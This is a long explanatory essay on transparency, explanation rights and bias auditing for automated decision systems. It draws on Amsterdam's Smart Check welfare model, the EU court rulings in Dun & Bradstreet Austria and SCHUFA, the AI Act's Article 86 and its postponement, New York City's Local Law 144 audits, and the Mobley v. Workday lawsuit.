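Being able to read a model can also help make it reliable. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had sent the asthma patients straight to intensive care, and that care had lowered their risk. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. In a model like Smart Check, a doctor would see that asthma lowered the score and could object before anyone used the model. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds compelling reasons against letting opaque systems act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

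### Do people get away with more than machines?

Another defence of opaque systems is that people are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that human decision makers do not meet. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without noticing and then invent a respectable reason. Officials justify a decision in a few sentences and do not describe the processes in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues want the same kind of justification from machines. They support a right to an explanation, but think a full account of a system's inner workings is often unnecessary and may not help.

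The philosopher Scott Hill criticizes the argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. According to Hill, it assumes that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and that if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If a caseworker and a model are equally hard to understand, an applicant may have good reason to demand more transparency from both. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further, arguing that some situations justify stricter transparency standards for algorithms than for people.

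Amsterdam applied a double standard to Smart Check and its caseworkers, more on bias than on transparency. Smart Check was easier to inspect than any caseworker, since anyone with the model could see exactly what had produced a score. The city stopped using it over possible discrimination and went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

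There are reasons to be stricter with a new model than with caseworkers. A flaw in the model affects every application, whereas caseworkers differ, and an applicant who seems suspicious to one may not to another. The city also had to show that the change was worth making, and Smart Check found hardly any more problems than caseworkers did. These reasons justified stopping the pilot, but they do not excuse the city for not correcting a bias it had already measured in its ordinary procedure.

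### Reasons as something owed to the applicant

A person may deserve reasons for a decision even when the system that made it is nearly always right. Zerilli and colleagues accept that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis, and that transparency may be valuable in itself, as a right to know. If a model were right about 95 of every 100 people it flagged, the other five would still need to know why it had flagged them in order to defend themselves.

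Smart Check could have provided part of what they needed. The invented applicant above could learn that her four addresses had led to the flag, and if one of them belonged to someone else, she could have the record corrected. But if all four were hers, she would have no allegation to respond to. Moving house is not wrong, and she would have learned only that people with many addresses had more problems in the past. By contrast, if a caseworker told her that her payslip showed more income than she had declared, she could explain the difference. Even a faithful explanation of the flag may not give a good reason for investigating her.

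De Zwart's main objection was that a city may not judge people by data about the past behaviour of others. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a body of welfare recipients and their advocates that advised the city, also objected. It considered processing everyone's data in this way disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A more accurate model might have weakened the council's objection, because it could have spared more honest people an investigation, but it would not have answered de Zwart's.

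The council could make detailed objections because the city had shown it the list of inputs. It called the use of birth year discriminatory, and the designers removed age from the model. It also asked the city to stop the project, but the city went ahead with the pilot. Welfare recipients could influence the model's design because they could inspect it, but they could not decide whether the city should use it.

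De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. If such a system flagged someone wrongly, that person might get an unnecessary letter, and the people it contacted would have much less need to know why they were flagged.

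## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: one person's right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that rating, and the dispute went to the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of how the system actually used her data. CK was asking about a single decision, whereas the journalists in Rotterdam and Amsterdam had studied how a model treated thousands of people.

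Her claim relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, state their point of view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, but the GDPR does not define "meaningful".

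### An order that nobody enforced

CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her the information. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to give her anything beyond what it had already sent, because of a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had produced the score. The court held that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the score, or at least by failing to give adequate reasons for not explaining it.

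That decision became final, but CK still got no explanation. She asked Vienna's city council to enforce it. The council refused because it considered the agency to have met its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to determine exactly what the agency must hand over. In February 2022 it referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the EU, whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) came more than five years after the Austrian ruling.

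### What the expert said she needed

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to give CK at least:

- the personal data about her that it had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

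The agency should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could verify these answers.

A hypothetical example shows what each item is for. An agency scores people by averaging three values, and the phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 40.

| Factor | Value 20 | Value 50 | Value 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
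| Age | Under 25 | 25–39 | 40 or over |
| Time at current address | Under 2 years | 2–5 years | Over 5 years |
| Unpaid bills in the neighbourhood | Many | Average | Few |

A 24-year-old woman has lived for three years in a neighbourhood with many unpaid bills. Her values are 20, 50 and 20, so her score is 90 / 3 = 30, and the company refuses her. If she sees her data, she can correct a wrong date of birth. She can redo the calculation with the formula and her three values. She needs the intervals to learn that her next birthday will raise her score by 10 points but the one after that will make no difference.

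None of this proves that the agency used the table. If it had rejected her because of someone else's debt and made up the table afterwards to fit her score, her own sum would still come to 30. But an invented table would probably give the wrong scores for other people, which is why the expert wanted their scores too.

She would also need other people's data to recalculate those scores, and those people have privacy rights too. The zero-knowledge proofs that researchers proposed for the US visa lottery could in principle let her check the scores without revealing anyone's data, if the credit agency had committed to its rule in advance.

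### A good rating and a refusal

The Vienna court wanted the agency's account verified because it saw clear signs that the account did not match the facts. The information CK received, including her score, showed that she had very good credit, but the profiling the phone company relied on had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

The mismatch does not prove that the agency lied, because it may have sent CK one score and the phone company another, calculated differently. But CK could not tell which had happened, and "equal weighting" did not help, because a score that averages favourable values should also be favourable. The Vienna court worried that if people could not check such an account, any company could give a false one and the right of access would be worthless.

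### What the Court of Justice required

The Court read Article 15(1)(h) together with the right to contest a decision. People cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it, so the Court held that the GDPR gives them a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. Even if the calculation is complex, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

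A company does not meet its duty to explain by merely sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court also quoted official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm.

The Court said the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This wording allows such an explanation but does not require it, and leaves the Vienna court to decide whether it is enough.

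The judgment does not go through the expert's list item by item, but it bears on most of it.

| Item on the expert's list | What the judgment means for it |
|---|---|
| CK's own data | She has a separate right to see them and check that they are correct |
| The formula | Not sufficient alone, and the agency need not always disclose all of it |
| Her value for each factor, and the intervals | Not required as such, but she must understand how the agency used her data |
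| Other people's scores | If these contain protected data, an authority or court decides whether she may see them |

The Court was more specific about the two conflicting ratings. If the agency had never given CK the profile it made for the phone company, she could obtain it through her right of access. If the ratings really differed, the agency would have to explain the difference and how it had arrived at the one that counted against her.

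The word "actually" in the ruling means that the explanation must be faithful. The expert had proposed giving CK everything she would need to test the agency's account herself, but the Court did not grant her all of it. She may therefore depend on a regulator or judge who has access to more information to test the account for her.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a business or trade secret of the company or anyone else. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the interests of the two sides have to be balanced case by case. Trade secrets can still limit what a person sees, but they cannot justify withholding all information.

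Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides whether the person may see all of it, part of it or none. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin, where neither he nor the judges saw the weights in COMPAS.

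This lets someone independent compare the company's account with its real calculation. How well that works depends on who does the comparing. The Vienna court needed an expert just to decide what to ask for, and the city council had accepted an account that the court later found contrary to the facts. A confidential review also gives the person little to contest, since she cannot point out a mistake in a table that only the judge has read.

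### Who owes the explanation

The phone company refused the contract, but only the credit agency knew how it had calculated the score. In such cases, the agency can say that it made no decision, and its client can say that it doesn't know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* on 7 December 2023, having suspended CK's case until that judgment.

A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the factors' weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company that makes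 such a decision without a valid exception violates the article whether or not the person objects.

These rulings are less clear for systems in which a person makes the final decision. In Rotterdam, the model selected people to investigate, and officials then decided whether to stop their benefits. A recipient invoking Article 22 would have to show either that her selection was itself a decision that significantly affected her, or that the officials had relied strongly on the score. An operator can make this harder to prove by adding a human reviewer, even one who nearly always approves the computer's recommendation.

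### What would have changed the result

The explanation the Court suggested is known as a counterfactual explanation. It describes a change in a person's data that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed this as a way to explain individual decisions without disclosing how the model works.

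The calculation looks for the smallest sufficient change. If x is the applicant's data, f(x) her score and t the threshold, it searches for altered data x′ that

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t,

where d measures the distance between the real and the altered data. A program can do this for a model of any complexity, because it only has to submit altered data and observe the scores.

For the 24-year-old woman in the invented example, three single changes would have been enough:

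| Change | Her three values | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 50, 20 | 30 | Refused |
| She is 25 | 50, 50, 20 | 40 | Accepted |
| She has lived at her address for over 5 years | 20, 80, 20 | 40 | Accepted |
| Her neighbourhood has an average number of unpaid bills | 20, 50, 50 | 40 | Accepted |

A letter with any of these facts would be short and true, and would reveal little of the formula. It could help her contest the decision. If the letter said she would have passed at age 25, and she was already 26, she would know the agency had the wrong date of birth.

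### Many true answers, and the company picks one

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticised such explanations in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), first because a single decision can have many of them. Even the small invented table offers three single changes, and a model with hundreds of inputs may offer thousands of combinations. To choose the "smallest", someone must first decide how to compare a year of age with a year at an address or a different neighbourhood. In the formula, d sets this comparison, and nothing in the data shows which d is right for a particular person.

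A recommended change may also be impossible, or may affect other inputs. Suppose the letter tells the woman that she would have passed in a neighbourhood with an average number of unpaid bills, so she moves to one. Her time at her address restarts from zero, so her values are now 20, 20 and 50, and her score is still 30. The letter was accurate about the formula, but acting on it did not help her. The agency may also have changed its formula by the time she applies again.

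The company usually makes these choices, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. In the example, the agency could always cite time at the address and never mention the neighbourhood, which may be a proxy for ethnic origin. The woman would receive a faithful explanation but not learn about the input she had the strongest reason to challenge.

A regulator could reduce this freedom by specifying how distance is measured, or by requiring several different counterfactuals in each letter. But the more counterfactuals a company discloses, the more easily a competitor can reconstruct its formula, which brings back the conflict with trade secrets. Someone also has to test whether each counterfactual is true, which is even harder when a language model writes the reasons for its own decisions.

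People who each read only their own letter can't see a pattern across applicants, even if every letter is honest. Suppose the agency refuses 30% of applicants in one part of the city and 10% in another, and every letter cites how long the applicant has lived at their address. Each recipient learns what would have helped them, but can't see the difference in refusal rates. Someone has to collect many people's results to find it, as ProPublica did with COMPAS scores.

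### Drivers who put their data together

Article 15 also lets people obtain a copy of their own data, whether or not a computer made a decision about them. If enough people share their copies, they can do analyses that would be impossible with only one. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) gives the example of Uber drivers, who have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

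Some Uber drivers had to go to court in the Netherlands to use their right of access. Uber argued that they were abusing this right by using it to gather evidence about their working conditions, but the judges rejected that argument. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give several drivers information about automated decisions that affected them, including decisions to close their accounts.

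Others have pooled what they received. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues worked with British drivers and union organisers to combine the records of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips. They compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and pay from trip to trip. Pay fell, Uber's share of the fare rose, drivers spent longer waiting for work, and earnings became more unequal between drivers.

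An explanation of one fare would not have shown any of this. But the method has its own weaknesses. The drivers volunteered and may differ from those who did not, and other things may have changed at the same time as the pricing. The method also finds effects, not causes, so it complements the kind of explanation CK wanted but does not replace it. Both the method and the explanation depend on the company sending complete and correct data.

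### The AI Act's right, and its postponement

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits.

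| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, including scores on which others rely strongly | Based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The organisation that used the system |
| Software covered | Any that processes personal data | Only AI systems, not rules that people wrote entirely by hand |

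Article 86 would therefore help people in cases such as Rotterdam's, where an official made the final decision. It would probably not cover Robodebt's division by 26, because people had defined that rule in full. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source of that right in a case like CK's.

It is now uncertain when people can use Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI passed quickly. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

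That law postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Until then, the act's requirements for these systems do not apply, including those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that several countries had still not appointed these authorities.

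The new law did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter and keeps the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Formally, the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines these does not apply until December 2027. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk before that date, so it does not yet have to explain any decisions.

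The act will apply to AI systems already in use on the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The delay gives companies 16 more months to introduce systems that qualify for this exemption. A private credit agency that starts using a model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

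Another amendment makes it easier to look for patterns across people. Organisations that build or use AI systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including artificial records, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendment does not require anyone to test for bias, except the developers of high-risk systems, who will have to examine their data for it.

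### Changes to the GDPR that are still pending

The rest of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and is not yet law. The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The phone company could then defend an automated refusal without showing that its staff could not have assessed CK themselves.

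EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit and employment. The EU's data protection regulators wanted to keep the prohibition in principle that the Court had found in Article 22, according to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a summary of their joint opinion by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

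The member states in the Council moved partway towards the critics' position. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council had apparently dropped the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions but keeps the Commission's looser reading of "necessary".

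The proposed limits on access requests could matter more to people like CK and the drivers. Under the current rules, a company may charge for or refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to extend this to people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might accuse a driver who wants to know why his pay fell, or a woman who wants a phone contract, of such abuse. The regulators, EDPB and EDPS (2026), accepted that companies need protection from abuse but objected to defining abuse by a request's purpose.

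The Council's June draft would instead require the company to show an abusive intention. Its examples include someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and someone who makes a request to harm a court case. The last example could still cause trouble for drivers who collect evidence against a platform, because the platform may accuse them of trying to harm a court case. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki, the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

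The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks between the institutions can begin only after Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February. Until a final text passes, companies must answer requests under the current GDPR, as the Court interpreted it in CK's case.

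## New York City's hiring law: bias audits arranged by employers

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, and it was the first law to require bias audits of commercial decision software. It gives job applicants statistics about how a tool treats groups of people, whereas EU law gave CK a right to an explanation of her own refusal. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and few have published an audit.

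### What the law requires

The New York City Council defined a covered tool as software, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgment in employment decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then defined "substantially" narrowly. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere, the law covers a tool only if the employer does at least one of these things with its output:

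- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence, such as a recruiter's judgment

Two employers can therefore run the same software on the same applicants, and only one of them may need an audit.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, adds that the law covers early screening as well as the final decision. But the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it does not cover software that searches a bank of old résumés.

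Most employers rent these tools from a software supplier. The supplier may arrange an audit for its customers, but only the employer is responsible for making sure one takes place. An auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or the supplier, have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a direct financial interest in either company. The city does not approve or license auditors, so the company that needs a good result also chooses the auditor. The employer has to publish only the most recent audit, so it could commission a second if it were unhappy with the first result.

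The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the selection rate of each group. The summary must also state how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualities the tool will assess.

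Under the department's guidance, an employer's notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability, but the employer does not otherwise have to offer a human review. An applicant who distrusts the tool can therefore usually avoid it only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out of the tool, which is more than the guidance requires.

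Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. *Null Compliance* gives a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each of 365 days. Local Law 144 requires no action after an audit, so an employer isn't fined for a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

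### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a retailer's tool decides which of 600 applicants get an interview.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Selected | 90 | 50 | 21 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 25% | 21% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

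Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US federal employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. Group C's ratio is below 0.8, and three more interviews would have brought it to exactly 0.8. The EEOC has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether there was discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the figures used to apply the rule but sets no minimum ratio.

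Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can expose the kind of hidden bias that Hans de Zwart warned about in Amsterdam, such as bias against migrant women.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio at that threshold is 6 / 14 = 0.43.

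### What the ratio leaves out

The law does not require audits to check whether a tool predicts good work. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for finding good staff, but its impact ratios would be close to 1 for every large group. If an employer has too few real cases, the law allows an audit to use invented "test data", and the city has set no standards for such data. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Some had tested randomly generated scores instead of real ones, and in others the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

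A tool can also select two groups at the same rate but make more mistakes with one of them. If each group has 100 applicants, 40 of them qualified, the tool might select 20 people from each. If all 20 selected from the first group are qualified but only 5 of the 20 from the second are, the tool has rejected 20 of the 40 qualified people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second, while the impact ratio is still 1. Checking for this is difficult because an employer never sees how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

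The audits need not cover age, disability or pregnancy, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still have perfect ratios for sex and race. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this gap partly to industry lobbying. The law also does not require an auditor to change one detail in a résumé and check whether the result changes, as researchers have done to measure bias in language models.

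An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Small groups do call for caution, because one selection can change their ratio substantially. If the highest selection rate is 30% and a group has ten applicants, selecting two of them gives a ratio of 0.67 and selecting three gives 1. But the exemption depends on a group's share of the data, so in a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable calculation. In the audits collected for *Null Compliance*, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

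An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool, if the employer contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. The companies don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose one employer's tool selects 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The auditor adds other employers' records, in which the tool selected 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women. The combined rates are 30% and 28.5%, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies using HireVue's tools seemed to have published results from the same analyses.

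Missing data cause even more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown origin, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

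If 50 more people had applied to the retailer without stating their race, group B's selection rate could be anything from 50 / 250 = 20%, if all 50 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, to 100 / 250 = 40%, if all 50 belonged to group B and the tool selected them. Group A's rate is 30%, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's could be as low as 0.67 or as high as 1.33.

On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high to treat a published ratio of 0.85 as a pass.

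### Why nobody can calculate a compliance rate

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students searched for audits in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work. After an hour of training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers had drawn the 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

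| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers without a public audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no public audit might not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters give other criteria more weight than the tool's output. It may also have paid for an audit and kept it private. If only 20 of the 391 employers had covered tools, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance, but if 300 had them, it would mean 6%. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

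Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, describing employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them as "almost unlimited". The city had first proposed a wider rule covering most automated hiring tools.

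Discretion probably also makes the published results look better than the tools are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 2024 study were below 0.8, but auditors had told researchers in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The researchers could not establish why, but employers have an obvious motive to withhold low ratios, because publishing one can help a rejected applicant sue for far more than the city's fine.

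The results look less favourable in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures measure different things, because a single audit contains many ratios. Both studies could examine only the audits that employers had chosen to publish. Gerchick and colleagues found audits from about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though not all such software scores people.

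### The state checks the city's enforcement

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city had relied mainly on complaints, and its information line mishandled them. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls never reached the right department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Its writers, Timko and Schmidt, work for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

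Complaints would be a poor guide even if every call got through, because rejected applicants rarely know whether a tool scored them and cannot know how much weight the recruiter gave the score.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated one of the department's checks. The department had looked at 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, in areas such as the bias auditor's independence, the data used and how companies posted the results. Because the sample included only companies that had published audits, the check could not show how many others were ignoring the law.

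*Null Compliance* had said the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that it had this power but rarely used it. In its reply, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without one, so employers that publish nothing still have little reason to fear an inspection.

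### Mobley v. Workday

A federal lawsuit takes a different approach, seeking to hold the software's supplier responsible for its effects. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, in the Northern District of California. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. New York's audits don't cover age or disability.

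Workday was not the employer that turned Mobley down, so he needed another ground for holding it liable. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, employers had plausibly handed over to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Mobley only had to make a plausible claim at that stage, so the court has not decided whether Workday was an agent or whether its software discriminated.

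On 16 May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide claim under the federal age discrimination law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the judge saw a possible "unified policy" in the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday has argued that the federal law does not let job applicants sue over a practice's unequal effects, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The court also kept the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

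The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age claim as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings, which draw on records that the parties had to disclose to each other. They contain details that no New York applicant could get from a published audit:

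- The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with the job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters.
- Two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.
- Of the roughly 600 employers that the plaintiffs described in their statements, 112 had enabled at least one of the features.

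Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that they report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from employers that used its AI features and those that did not. That comparison is weak because nearly all the people who join such a lawsuit have been rejected. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each kind of employer.

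Nobody can make that comparison yet, because the records disclosed so far do not include applicants' ages. A court can only order a company to hand over data that someone has collected. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday also says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that the court could therefore judge Workday's role only one job at a time. Employers use the same argument in New York when they say that a tool does not "substantially" assist their decisions. If the argument succeeds in both places, a tool may influence thousands of rejections without an audit, and applicants may be unable to sue its supplier as a group. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

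### False assurance, or a first set of records

Critics fear that a weak audit is worse than none, because it lets a company advertise fairness that nobody has tested. When the law took effect, news reports said companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", but the law has never required that. Gerchick and colleagues found a supplier that said its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening, although the published audit did not state how many applicants were in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green. One auditor gave passes even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and none of its published audits recorded a fail.

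Better statistics would not remove this danger if the auditor depends on the company for data. Auditors hired by an employer typically cannot examine the supplier's model or training data, and a company that knows about an audit may alter its answers. The same risk arises with Meta's advertisement library.

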